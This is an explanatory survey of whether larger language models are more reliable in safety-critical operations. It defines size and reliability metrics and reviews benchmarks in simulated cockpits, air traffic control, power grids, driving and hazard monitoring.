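# Model size and the reliability of language models in safety-critical operations

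## What model size, reliability and a safety-critical task mean

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text one small piece, called a token, at a time. With access to tools, it can also act as an agent, querying databases, sending commands and working through a task in many steps. Developers release these models in a range of sizes. Larger models generally score higher on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but they cost more to run and tend to answer more slowly. A power-grid operator, airline, emergency department or network security team that wants to use a model therefore has to decide how large a model to pay for.

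Average test scores are only part of that decision. Operators also need to know whether the model will behave the same way from one day to the next, whether its answers contradict one another, and how much damage its errors could cause. Researchers have begun to measure whether size helps with these things too, but their results depend heavily on how they define size and reliability.

### Parameters, siblings and product tiers

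A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical weights that are adjusted in training and used to turn an input into an output. A dense model uses every parameter to produce every token, so a single number describes its size. Many current models instead have a mixture-of-experts design. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes this design, in which a layer holds several smaller blocks of weights, called experts, and a routing function picks a few of them for each token. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters and are often a small part of the total.

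Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, has 47 billion parameters in total, of which about 13 billion are active for each token. Each layer has eight experts, and the router selects two of them. If s is the part that all tokens share and e is the part belonging to one expert, then s + 8e = 47 and s + 2e = 13, so e is about 5.7 billion and s about 1.7 billion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the amount of computation per token depends on the active count. The memory requirement depends on the total, because all eight experts have to be loaded.

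Even the active count depends on whether it includes the input embeddings (the table that converts each token into numbers). *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), the technical report of a model for Indian languages, gives a total of 31.75 billion parameters, with 3.31 billion active without the input embeddings and 3.75 billion with them. This model is about four times as large as a dense model of 8 billion parameters by the total count, but less than half as large by the active count. A claim that larger models are steadier therefore needs to specify which count it uses.

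A model family is the set of models that one developer releases under one name, usually in several sizes. Models of different sizes in the same family and generation are siblings, and three or more siblings tested under the same conditions form a size series. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), for example, presents that model as the second in the Claude 5.5 family, after Opus 5.5 and ahead of Haiku 5.5. Siblings are limited to one generation because performance can differ greatly between generations. Sonnet 5.5 scored 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, while its predecessor Sonnet 5, sold at the same price per token, scored 10.3%. A reader comparing a small model of one generation with a large model of another could easily mistake such a change for an effect of size. Siblings also differ in their training, but they share a developer and a period.

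Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, and developers often put the number in its name, but what counts as small changes from year to year. Llama 2 70B was the largest model in its family when Meta released it in 2023. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that look after industrial equipment, placed Llama 3 70B in its "medium-to-small" group.

Developers of closed models usually don't publish parameter counts. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for basic information about their models, a category that includes model size. Anthropic does not publish parameter counts for its Claude models either. Names such as mini, Flash and Haiku at the lower end, and Pro and Opus at the upper end, are product tiers. Anthropic's *Claude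 Haiku 5.5* page describes the model by its price, the length of text it can handle and its suitability for high-volume jobs like classification. Osmani (2026), in *Which Claude model should you build with?*, loosely refers to moving up to a "bigger" model, but sorts the tiers by task and cost. OpenAI's *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (2026) likewise offers "a choice of models for different kinds of work".

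Price is a poor substitute for an undisclosed parameter count. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI priced Sol and Luna, its middle and lower tiers, at half or less of what their predecessors had cost, and attributed the cut to better inference (the running of a trained model) and caching. Luna and Haiku 5.5 also start at the same price, ten cents per million input tokens and fifty cents per million output tokens. Nobody outside the two companies can work out a parameter count from these prices. Haiku presumably has fewer parameters than the Opus model of its generation, but outsiders do not know how many fewer, or whether the difference is in total or active parameters. A finding about "small" and "large" closed models is therefore strictly a finding about cheaper and more expensive products.

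### What makes a task safety-critical

A safety-critical operational task is part of running a real system where a wrong output could lead to injury, death or major damage. Examples include clearing an aircraft to descend, switching a transmission line and setting a drug dose in an emergency department. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses a narrower term in its advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which describes a safety-critical function as one whose failure when the aircraft needs it would be catastrophic. The circular also gives the rate the FAA will tolerate for each class of failure.

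| Class of failure | Typical effect | Tolerated average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million or less |
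| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less |

The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the figure of one in a billion from an overall objective of less than one accident in 10 million flight hours. It assumes that a typical large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each condition may contribute at most a hundredth of the total, or one accident in a billion flight hours.

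No ordinary test of a language model can confirm failure rates this low. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A thousand runs without a failure would therefore support a claim of fewer than 3 failures per 1,000 runs, and a claim of less than one failure per billion hours would require about three billion hours without a failure. Tests with hundreds or thousands of runs can show that one model fails more often than another, but not that either is reliable enough to use in an aircraft.

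The FAA treats the numbers only as a supplement to engineering judgment. It also requires designers to assume that any single element may fail during any flight, however unlikely that is, and to make sure that the failure would not be catastrophic. Engineers applying this rule to a language model would have to build a system that survives a wrong output from the model. With a more reliable model, the system would use its backup less often but would still need one.

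### Four dimensions of reliability

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that this definition does not yet transfer to AI agents. Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a failure (an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route), and nobody can list in advance the requests an agent will receive. The group therefore looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car making and other safety-critical industries judge their systems, and found four concerns that recur under different names: consistency, robustness, predictability and the severity of failures. They turned these into twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

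A system is consistent if it behaves the same way each time it runs under the same conditions. Standards for flight software require deterministic behaviour, and those for nuclear plants require safety systems to act reproducibly within tight time limits. An agent's consistency includes whether it reaches the same outcome, takes similar actions in a similar order, and uses a similar amount of time and money. For comparing model sizes, the most important part of run-to-run consistency is whether the outcome repeats.

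A system is robust if it keeps working when conditions depart from the normal. Aviation engineers test equipment against extreme temperatures, vibration and lightning. In the car industry, the SOTIF standard covers cases where every component works as designed but the vehicle still fails, for instance because a scene exceeds what its sensors can handle. To measure robustness in agents, Rabanser and colleagues disturb the tools, the data formats or the wording of the request, then divide the accuracy under disturbance by the normal accuracy and cap the result at 1. The ratio doesn't reflect how accurate the model was to begin with, so a model that solves 30% of its tasks with or without rewording scores 1, while a model that drops from 90% to 81% scores 0.9.

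Predictability is whether people can tell when a system is likely to fail. Nuclear engineers model thousands of possible failures and their probabilities, and many safety systems switch to a restricted safe mode when uncertainty passes a threshold. A language model can state its confidence in an answer, but that confidence needs both calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination means that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a controller decide which answers to check. Abstention, where the model declines to answer or says that it does not know, also depends on how well the model can estimate whether it is right.

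The fourth dimension is safety, which Rabanser and colleagues define in a deliberately narrow sense as how severe the consequences are when something goes wrong. Their score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a set rule and the average severity of those breaches. A low-severity breach counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. An agent that commits low-severity breaches in 10% of its tasks therefore scores 0.975, the same as one that commits high-severity breaches in 2.5%. In a control room the second agent could be by far the worse choice, and the aviation table above would treat the two quite differently. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score so that good behaviour on most tasks cannot hide a rare catastrophe.

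Other researchers define reliability differently. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) keeps the four dimensions and adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory. Researchers disagree more sharply about whether reliability should include accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues exclude it because a modest system can be highly reliable within its limits, while a very capable one can be erratic. One objection is that a sufficiently capable model would automatically be reliable, since a model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfectly accurate model but reply that agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) instead defines reliability as success that repeats across runs, which includes accuracy. Whether accuracy is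 included greatly affects any conclusion about model size.

### Repeating an answer and contradicting it

Logical consistency is the absence of contradiction among a model's answers to related questions, or between its reasoning and its conclusion. It is a different property from run-to-run consistency. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, reports that Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether an albatross is not an organism.

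If the model gave this pair of answers a hundred times in a row, it would be right on one question and wrong on the other every time. It would pass a test that checks only whether its answer to each question stays the same, because the contradiction shows only when the two answers are compared. In a grid control room, such a model might confirm that a line is live when one engineer asks if it is live, and confirm that it is dead when another asks if it is dead.

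Researchers also test relations other than negation. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) includes transitivity (if a golden retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal, then a golden retriever is a mammal), implication, and mutual exclusivity, where two statements cannot both be true. A model can also give an answer that contradicts its own reasoning, for example by working out step by step that two aircraft will pass too close to each other and then clearing both to continue.

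Robustness to rewording is closely related to logical consistency. Rewording a question should leave a model's answer unchanged, while negating the question should reverse it. Models fail the two kinds of test for different reasons and can pass one but not the other. Testers can detect contradictions without knowing the correct answer. If a model says that an electrical line is live and also that it is dead, one of those answers must be wrong. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared accuracy and consistency directly and found that accuracy does not guarantee consistency.

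### Counting repeated successes

To measure run-to-run consistency, a researcher runs each task several times and records success or failure. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a given task, and T is the number of tasks, the outcome consistency of Rabanser and colleagues is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)²:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

The square comes from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The score drops steeply as p moves away from 0 or 1. An airline's agent that approves a refund in three of five identical requests has p = 0.6 and scores only 0.04.

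The formula gives somewhat inflated scores when there are few runs. The observed success rate varies by chance around the true one, which adds 4p(1 − p)/K to the expected score, where p is the true success rate and K is the number of runs. A model with a true success rate of 90% on a task should score 0.64, but it will average about 0.71 in tests of five runs. Scores from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not directly comparable.

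Two older measures count successes over k runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and programmers use it where they can generate many attempts and keep the one that passes a check. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k runs succeed. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then for a single task

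pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k,

and the researcher averages the results over all tasks. In practice p is unknown, so the usual estimate of pass^k counts combinations. Suppose that a model succeeds in four of five runs. Ten different pairs of runs are possible, six of them consist of two successes, and the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. The method assumes that the runs are interchangeable, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) spells out: earlier attempts must leave nothing behind that affects later ones. A simulator can guarantee that with a reset. A real power grid, after a wrong switching command, cannot.

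Pass^k is the natural measure for operations that allow no second try. *AssetOpsBench* adopted it because industrial operators need consistent behaviour and cannot rerun a job until it works. By default, however, the benchmark reports pass^1, which is ordinary accuracy. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that many studies also report only the first-attempt success rate, often from a single run. These results do not show how consistently a model succeeds.

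Two invented models illustrate how far these measures can diverge. A small model always solves half of its tasks and always fails the other half. A large model solves each task 90% of the time.

| Measure | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |
| Pass@5 | 50% | 99.999% |
| Pass^5 | 50% | 59% |
| Pass^10 | 50% | 35% |

The small model is much more consistent, but the large one is more likely to complete a randomly chosen task correctly five times in a row, with a chance of about 59% (0.9⁵) compared with the small model's 50%. Over seven runs, the large model's chance falls to 48%, and it keeps falling with more runs, while the small model's stays at 50%. Which model is "more reliable" therefore depends on the measure and even on the number of repetitions.

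It also matters whether the operators know beforehand which half of the tasks the small model always solves. If they do, they can restrict it to those and rely on it completely. Otherwise they will also give it the other half, which it gets wrong every time. Rabanser and colleagues make the same point about an agent with 60% accuracy, which is far easier to manage when it fails on a fixed set of tasks than when it fails at random. The table also doesn't distinguish a failure that leaves a log entry in the wrong folder from one that cuts power to a hospital.

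## Tests on simulated operations: flight, power grids, driving and cyber defence

Researchers can learn how a model would behave in a cockpit or control room by having it do a simulated version of the job. In some simulations the model operates switches and has to deal with the consequences, in others it responds to a recording of a real event, and in many it only answers written questions. Most of the researchers wanted to know whether language models could do the work at all, and few set out to study model size. They tested a mixture of models, so the evidence about size comes mainly from tests that happened to include models of different sizes from the same family.

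### Emergencies in a simulated cockpit

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a working operation. It simulates the systems of two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44. The model acts as the pilot monitoring, who handles systems and switches while a colleague flies. The 73 tasks include engine failures, fires and electrical faults, and in each one the model reads instruments, sets controls and decides when it has finished. The simulator clears a fire only after the model has taken the steps in the aircraft's handbook. The model gets no checklist, so it must supply the procedure itself.

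A run counts as a success only if the model reaches every goal of the procedure and breaks none of the safety rules that the researchers took from the handbook. Twelve models each attempted every task three times, or 219 runs per model. The table converts the published rates for eight of the models into counts.

| Model | Successful runs (of 219) | Runs that broke a safety rule (of 219) | Tasks solved in all three runs (of 73) |
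|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 159 | 6 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 130 | 1 | 31 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 129 | 21 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 101 | 7 | 21 |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 22 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 64 | 31 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 41 | 35 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 27 | 44 | 2 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.7 Max succeeded almost equally often, but Gemini broke a safety rule in one run and Qwen in 21. Qwen was more repeatable, though, solving 37 tasks all three times, compared with Gemini's 31.

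Two pairs of related models allow a comparison by size. Qwen3.5 397B, with 17 billion active parameters, did better on all three measures than Qwen3.5 122B, which has 10 billion. DeepSeek-V4 Pro likewise did better than Flash, the lower tier of the same generation. Flash broke a safety rule more than four times as often as Pro and reliably solved 6 tasks, compared with Pro's 21. The gap between the Qwen models is much narrower. The larger one reliably solved 4 tasks and the smaller one 2, a difference that could easily be chance.

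A model that succeeds more often will usually solve more tasks three times in a row, so these figures alone don't show that larger models are more consistent. DeepSeek-V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 had almost the same number of successful runs (101 and 100), but DeepSeek solved 21 tasks all three times and GLM only 15. Across all twelve models, 268 of the 876 model-task pairs (31%) produced both successes and failures.

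Yuan and colleagues also checked whether a model that left out a required step had carried it out in another run of the same task. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most successful model, had done so for 88% of its 25 recorded omissions, so it could usually carry out the step but did not do so consistently. Size made no consistent difference within the Qwen and DeepSeek families. The larger Qwen model had carried out the missing step in another run in 46% of cases and the smaller one in 58%, while DeepSeek-V4 Pro had done so in 71% and the smaller Flash in 61%.

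The researchers then read 557 failed runs from four models that show their reasoning, and sorted the errors by whether the model had given a reason for them. From the least to the most successful model, the numbers of errors without a reason were 526, 241, 109 and 114. The number with a reason varied much less, staying between 117 and 164.

Several of these justifications came up in more than one model. All four models opened the cabin vents to clear smoke from an electrical fire while the fire warning was still on, which the Cessna handbook forbids. Three closed the cowl flap on a burning Piper engine to starve the fire of air, although the handbook says to open it. Each action would seem sensible to someone who knows about fires in general but not about that aircraft.

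Better models gained much less on the 20 tasks from the emergencies where such shared reasons occurred than on 20 other tasks that had been equally hard for the weakest models. Across the twelve models, a rise of 10 percentage points in overall success went with a rise of about 4 points on the first group and about 14 on the second. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40% of its runs on the first group and 80% on the second. Aviation rules require a backup, but a second language model would be a poor check on the first if both make the same mistake about the vents.

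### Predicting the next second of a flight

Other flight studies test forecasting, without having the models act. For *PilotBench*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded 708 flight segments in two types of light aircraft and asked 41 language models to predict position, speed, attitude and other readings one step ahead. The models ran at temperature zero, so they chose the most probable token each time, and the study reports one set of scores per model.

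The table shows the mean absolute error and root mean square error of four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Root mean square error squares each error before averaging, so it gives large errors much more weight.

| Qwen2.5 model | Mean absolute error | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 35.5 | 110.2 |
| 14B | 14.1 | 42.3 |
| 32B | 13.1 | 32.7 |
| 72B | 11.9 | 16.4 |

On the first measure, most of the improvement comes between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the five-fold increase from 14 to 72 billion cuts the error by only another 15%. On the second measure, the same increase cuts the error by 61%. Beyond 14 billion parameters, then, the larger models mainly avoided big misses. The average error barely reflects this improvement, which may matter more to an operator than a lower average.

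Among the models that reliably gave usable answers, Qwen3 32B nevertheless had the lowest average error, 9.5. It has fewer than half the parameters of Qwen2.5 72B but comes from a later generation. Qwen3 14B, from the same generation, had an error of 150. Size hardly explains that result, since Qwen2.5 14B has the same number of parameters and had an error of 14.1. A 32B model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1 had an error of 68.9, five times that of Qwen2.5 32B. QVQ 72B was very accurate when it answered, but it returned a complete answer in only 2.7% of cases.

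FlightPatchNet, a conventional forecasting program, had an error of 7.0. Its error stayed below 8 during climb and approach, where the language models' errors rose above 13. An operator that needs only numerical forecasts has little reason to use a language model of any size.

A follow-up study, *FLY-EVAL++* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), screened 66 models and fully scored the 21 that reliably returned all 45 required readings. Two of its five scores measure accuracy. The predictive score divides each error by the reading's possible range. The safety score gives full marks for errors of up to half a knot in airspeed or one foot in altitude, and none for errors of 5 knots or 10 feet. Elsewhere, the benchmark permits altitudes from −1,000 to 60,000 feet. If the predictive score uses the same range, a 10-foot error barely lowers that score but loses every altitude mark in the safety score.

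This difference in scale largely explains the study's main result, that models with nearly equal predictive scores can have very different safety scores. The safety score measures precision in readings that matter for safety, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a model has proposed anything dangerous.

| Model | Predictive score | Safety score, one reading given | Safety score, three-step forecast |
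|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0 | 91.2 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.8 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 91.5 | 61.4 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 91.5 | 60.9 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 91.7 | 60.5 | 73.8 |

The three Qwen models score almost the same on everything, so neither total nor active parameter count predicts their scores. The largest model has more than seven times as many total parameters as the smallest. Qwen3 235B has 22 billion active parameters, fewer than the dense Qwen3 32B.

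DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 have the same number of parameters, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model to reason at length before answering. R1's safety score is 27 points higher than V3's when each model gets a single reading and predicts the next second. The two models tie when they get three successive readings and forecast three seconds ahead. Wu and colleagues therefore found that post-training had a large effect at constant size, but that the effect depended on how much information the model had.

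### Standing in for an air traffic controller

Air traffic controllers work through conversation, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, transcribed the 36 radio exchanges from a Cessna's tour of San Francisco Bay and had nine models answer the pilot in the controller's place. Six of the models were open-weight, with between 7 and 47 billion parameters, and three were closed. The researchers varied the instructions, examples and conversation history in 20 combinations and ran each combination three times per model, for 540 conversations in total.

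GPT-5.5 graded a selection of the replies from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. The table shows the grades on three of these criteria for the models most relevant to the effect of size.

| Model | Correct for the situation | Free of invented facts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.75 | 2.68 | 1.99 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.70 | 2.00 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.00 | 2.33 | 2.20 |
| Mixtral 8x7B (47B) | 1.32 | 1.82 | 1.45 |
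| GPT-5.4 mini | 2.57 | 3.20 | 2.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.86 | 3.77 | 3.13 |

Among the open models, larger ones were not consistently better. Qwen2.5 32B gave slightly more correct answers than the other Qwen2.5 models, but the 7B model's replies contained fewer invented frequencies, weather reports and other facts. Mixtral, the largest open model by total parameters, came last on nearly every criterion because it often produced explanations instead of radio calls. GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.4 mini on all seven criteria, though the grader came from the same developer. The grader scored only the 25 replies in each combination that most resembled the real controller's, so the grades reflect every model's best replies. A human expert who checked 180 of the replies scored them 0.8 points higher overall but ranked the models in a similar order.

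All nine models were better at sounding like controllers than at choosing the right instruction. They averaged about 4.1 for using the aircraft's call sign properly and about 2.1 for the instruction itself. They all also struggled in long conversations. Under the most detailed set of instructions, models began to answer "Roger" when the pilot needed a clearance, and each such reply made the next one more likely. Replacing a model's earlier replies with the real controller's improved the results for every model, large or small.

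Ghazanfari and colleagues report that scores varied little between the three runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.04 on any measure of similarity to the real controller's words. This is the study's only evidence on run-to-run consistency, and 0.04 is large relative to some of the differences between models. On one of these measures, the average gap between closed and open models was 0.059, and the gaps between the Qwen models were smaller still, so variation between runs could hide them.

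Similarity is also a poor measure of safety. Late in the flight, while still in the air, the pilot told the tower that the aircraft would land and stop. GPT-5.4 mini cleared it to land, but Qwen2.5 14B told it to contact ground control for taxi instructions, on a frequency the model had made up. The expert and the automatic grader both gave Qwen's reply the lowest mark for safety, yet its similarity in meaning to the real controller's reply was 0.56, higher than any model's average in the study. A model could therefore alternate between safe and unsafe replies from run to run while its similarity score hardly changed.

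### Power-system calculations and grid rules

The power studies test the knowledge and calculation behind grid operations, but no model in them operates a grid. *PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) contains 200 questions in five groups. Models had to calculate electrical quantities, work out which parts of a network are connected, find violations of operating limits, notice false assumptions, and recognise when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. Ten models answered each question once, without tools.

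The average model got 39% right. Two open models from the same generation, Qwen3.5 27B and Qwen3.5 9B, allow a direct comparison of sizes.

| Type of question (40 each) | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 35% | 55% |
| Network connections | 20% | 32.5% |
| Operating limits | 17.5% | 25% |
| False assumptions | 60% | 80% |
| Missing information | 65% | 82.5% |
| All questions | 39.5% | 55% |

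With 40 questions in a group, each percentage has a margin of error of up to about 15 points, so a single row is weak evidence. But the larger model leads in all five groups, and its overall lead of 15.5 points is about three times the standard error for two samples of 200. It was also much slower, with a median time for a calculation of more than 11 minutes, compared with 50 seconds for the smaller model. That delay would be acceptable to an engineer planning next month's maintenance but too long for a controller dealing with an overloaded line.

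Across model families, larger models did not always score higher. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, which was trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, answered 35.5% correctly, while Gemma 3 12B answered 21.5% correctly. The 7B model also did slightly better than Qwen3.5 27B on network connections, with 35%. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest architecture, reasoning settings and training as possible reasons, but did not test them separately.

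Tools made GPT-5.4, the best model tested, more accurate. It answered 70% of the questions about network connections correctly from memory and the question text. With verified data on the network it got 97.5% right, and the data introduced no new errors. In a separate test of choosing where to connect generators to a local network, it found the best location in 20% of cases on its own and in 70% when it could try out candidates in a power-flow program over five rounds. A simple rule of thumb combined with the same program reached 55% in a fraction of a second, so a good part of the gain came from the program.

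Operators also have to follow grid codes, the regulations for connecting equipment to a network and running it. In *GridCodex*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built a system that looks up the relevant passages and has a model use them to answer questions. They tested different models on questions about the Dutch rules, keeping the rest of the system the same. They scored answer quality, mainly correctness, and faithfulness, meaning how well the answer agrees with the retrieved passages.

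| Model that wrote the answer | Answer quality | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 0.852 | 0.968 |
| Qwen3 235B, without reasoning | 0.795 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 0.740 | 0.995 |

The larger model gave better answers but strayed from the documents more often. Shi and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to connect clauses and draw inferences that the text does not state. In regulatory work, such an inference may be what the engineer needs, but it may also introduce a requirement that doesn't exist.

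Model size may not explain the trade-off between quality and faithfulness, because a version of the 235B model that answers without reasoning first also scored somewhat lower on quality and higher on faithfulness than the version that reasons. Qwen3 235B was also the automatic grader, so it graded its own answers. If it favoured them, its lead in quality is overstated. Its lower faithfulness score is harder to explain this way, because favouritism would have raised that score.

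Looking up the rules also made a bigger difference than using the larger model. On the Dutch questions, a general-purpose model without access to the documents scored 0.602 for quality, while the 30B model with the full system scored 0.740.

### Answering drivers' questions about the road

The longest series of model sizes comes from a driving study, *Safety4DM* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It worked with dynamic maps, which are shared databases that combine observations from vehicles, roadside sensors and the cloud. The study's system lets a driver ask in ordinary language, for example, whether the road ahead is flooded or how much distance the car needs to stop. A language model sorts the question into one of 18 types and picks out the details, and a conventional program does the calculation. The researchers tested 17 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 7,266 questions about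 simulated traffic.

All three model families tested at several sizes improved as they grew, but they passed 90% accuracy at very different sizes: Qwen3 at 4 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1 at 14 billion and Gemma 3 only at 27 billion. DeepSeek-R1 7B scored 47%, half the score of the smaller Qwen3 4B. One reason for the gap may be that the researchers developed their prompts on Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged for the other families. By about 30 billion parameters, however, all three families scored between 94% and 97%.

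Average accuracy in the Qwen3 family barely rises above 4 billion parameters. The pattern is different for errors on the four kinds of question that matter most directly for a collision: time to collision, time gap to the vehicle ahead, safe speed and stopping distance. The last column of the table shows the total of those errors, calculated from the published percentages.

| Qwen3 model | Average accuracy | Wrong answers to 1,421 collision-related questions |
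|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 43.7% | 1,067 |
| 1.7B | 66.3% | 409 |
| 4B | 94.7% | 52 |
| 8B | 94.5% | 20 |
| 14B | 96.3% | 12 |
| 30B | 96.6% | 7 |

From 4 to 30 billion parameters, average accuracy rises by two percentage points, while these errors fall from 52 to 7. That fall is too large to be chance, although the smaller differences in the last few steps, such as 12 errors against 7, could be. A buyer who chose the 4B model because average accuracy had levelled off would accept several times as many wrong answers about stopping distances and safe speeds. Qwen3 30B is a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters, fewer than the 4B model uses, so in this series the improvement follows total parameters rather than active ones.

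These models do well partly because a program finds the vehicles and does the arithmetic for them. When Zhou and colleagues removed the program and left both tasks to GPT-oss 20B, its accuracy fell from 96% to 34%. How large a model needs to be therefore depends on how much the program does, and a system that left more to the model would probably need a larger one.

A second experiment, on photographs, shows how training can substitute for size. Three Qwen3-VL models had to identify floodwater, snow or obstacles on a road and grade their severity.

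| Model | Correct before extra training | Correct after extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 32.5% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 66.0% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 70.3% | 89.6% |

Before the extra training on road images, the 8B model was more than twice as accurate as the 2B model. Afterwards they were two points apart, and the trained 2B model was well ahead of the untrained 8B model. The trained models at all three sizes recognised floodwater at least 99% of the time, but they still got both the water and its depth right in only 77% to 79% of cases, and the depth determines whether a car can drive through.

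### Combined sensor warnings and attack investigation

Building and factory monitoring raises a different problem, because a situation can be dangerous even though no single reading is. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave five models 60 sets of sensor readings. In 20 of them every reading was below its limit but several were high at once. Occupational hygienists assess such mixtures by dividing each concentration by its limit and adding up the results:

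E = C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … + Cₙ/Lₙ

In one case the air held 56 parts per million of carbon monoxide (limit 70), 1,640 parts per million of carbon dioxide (limit 2,000), 44 micrograms of fine dust per cubic metre (limit 55) and 810 parts per billion of organic vapours (limit 1,000). Each reading is about 80% of its limit, but as fractions of their limits the four readings add up to 3.23, and a total above 1 calls for caution.

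The models almost always went through the sensors one by one and concluded that the environment was safe. On a scale from 0 to 1, their scores for recognising the hazard ranged from 0 to 0.21. When they only had to compare a single reading with its limit, they scored between 0.975 and 1. DeepSeek's model was a partial exception, scoring 0.59 for recommending suitable actions in the combined cases, while none of the others exceeded 0.17.

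Some of the low scores reflect how the answers were marked. Iqbal gave full credit for recognising a hazard only when the model stated its verdict and the reason together, and calls the resulting scores lower bounds. The formula is meant for substances that affect the body in similar ways, and it is debatable whether dust and carbon dioxide do. The study also provides little evidence about size. Llama 3.1 8B is the only one of the five models with a stated parameter count, and it did about as badly on the combined cases as GPT-4o, a much more expensive product. Each model answered every question three times, but at temperature zero, and the averaged results do not show whether its answers changed.

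In cyber defence, one benchmark of attack investigation found that smaller models matched or beat larger ones. But it compared the best of three small models with the best of two large ones, which favours the small group. If all five models were equally good and ranked by chance, a small model would come first 60% of the time. If the chance differences in their scores followed a normal distribution, the best of three would beat the best of two by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. A narrow win for the small models is therefore no evidence that they are better, although a tie would still suggest that the larger ones have no great advantage.

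### Minimum size and flattening returns

Below a certain size, models in these studies often failed to give answers in a usable format, so their judgment could not be assessed. In the screening for *FLY-EVAL++*, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters never returned its forecast in machine-readable form. Qwen3-VL 2B broke the required format 233 times before its extra training, and the 4B model only twice. Software that depends on such answers would stop working, which is easy to notice. The minimum workable size varied almost sevenfold between model families on the same driving questions, and it fell when researchers added training or gave part of the work to a conventional program.

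The size at which larger models stop doing much better depends on the difficulty of the test as well as on the models. When Wu and colleagues gave 21 models three successive flight readings and asked only for the next second, all of them scored above 94, so the test was too easy to distinguish large models from very large ones. The cockpit emergencies were harder. Even the best model failed more than a quarter of its runs, and the higher-tier model clearly outperformed its sibling in one of the two pairs. Average performance can also level off while serious errors continue to fall, as happened in the Qwen2.5 flight forecasts and the Qwen3 answers about collisions. Those two series are the best evidence in this group of studies that larger models fail less severely than their smaller siblings.

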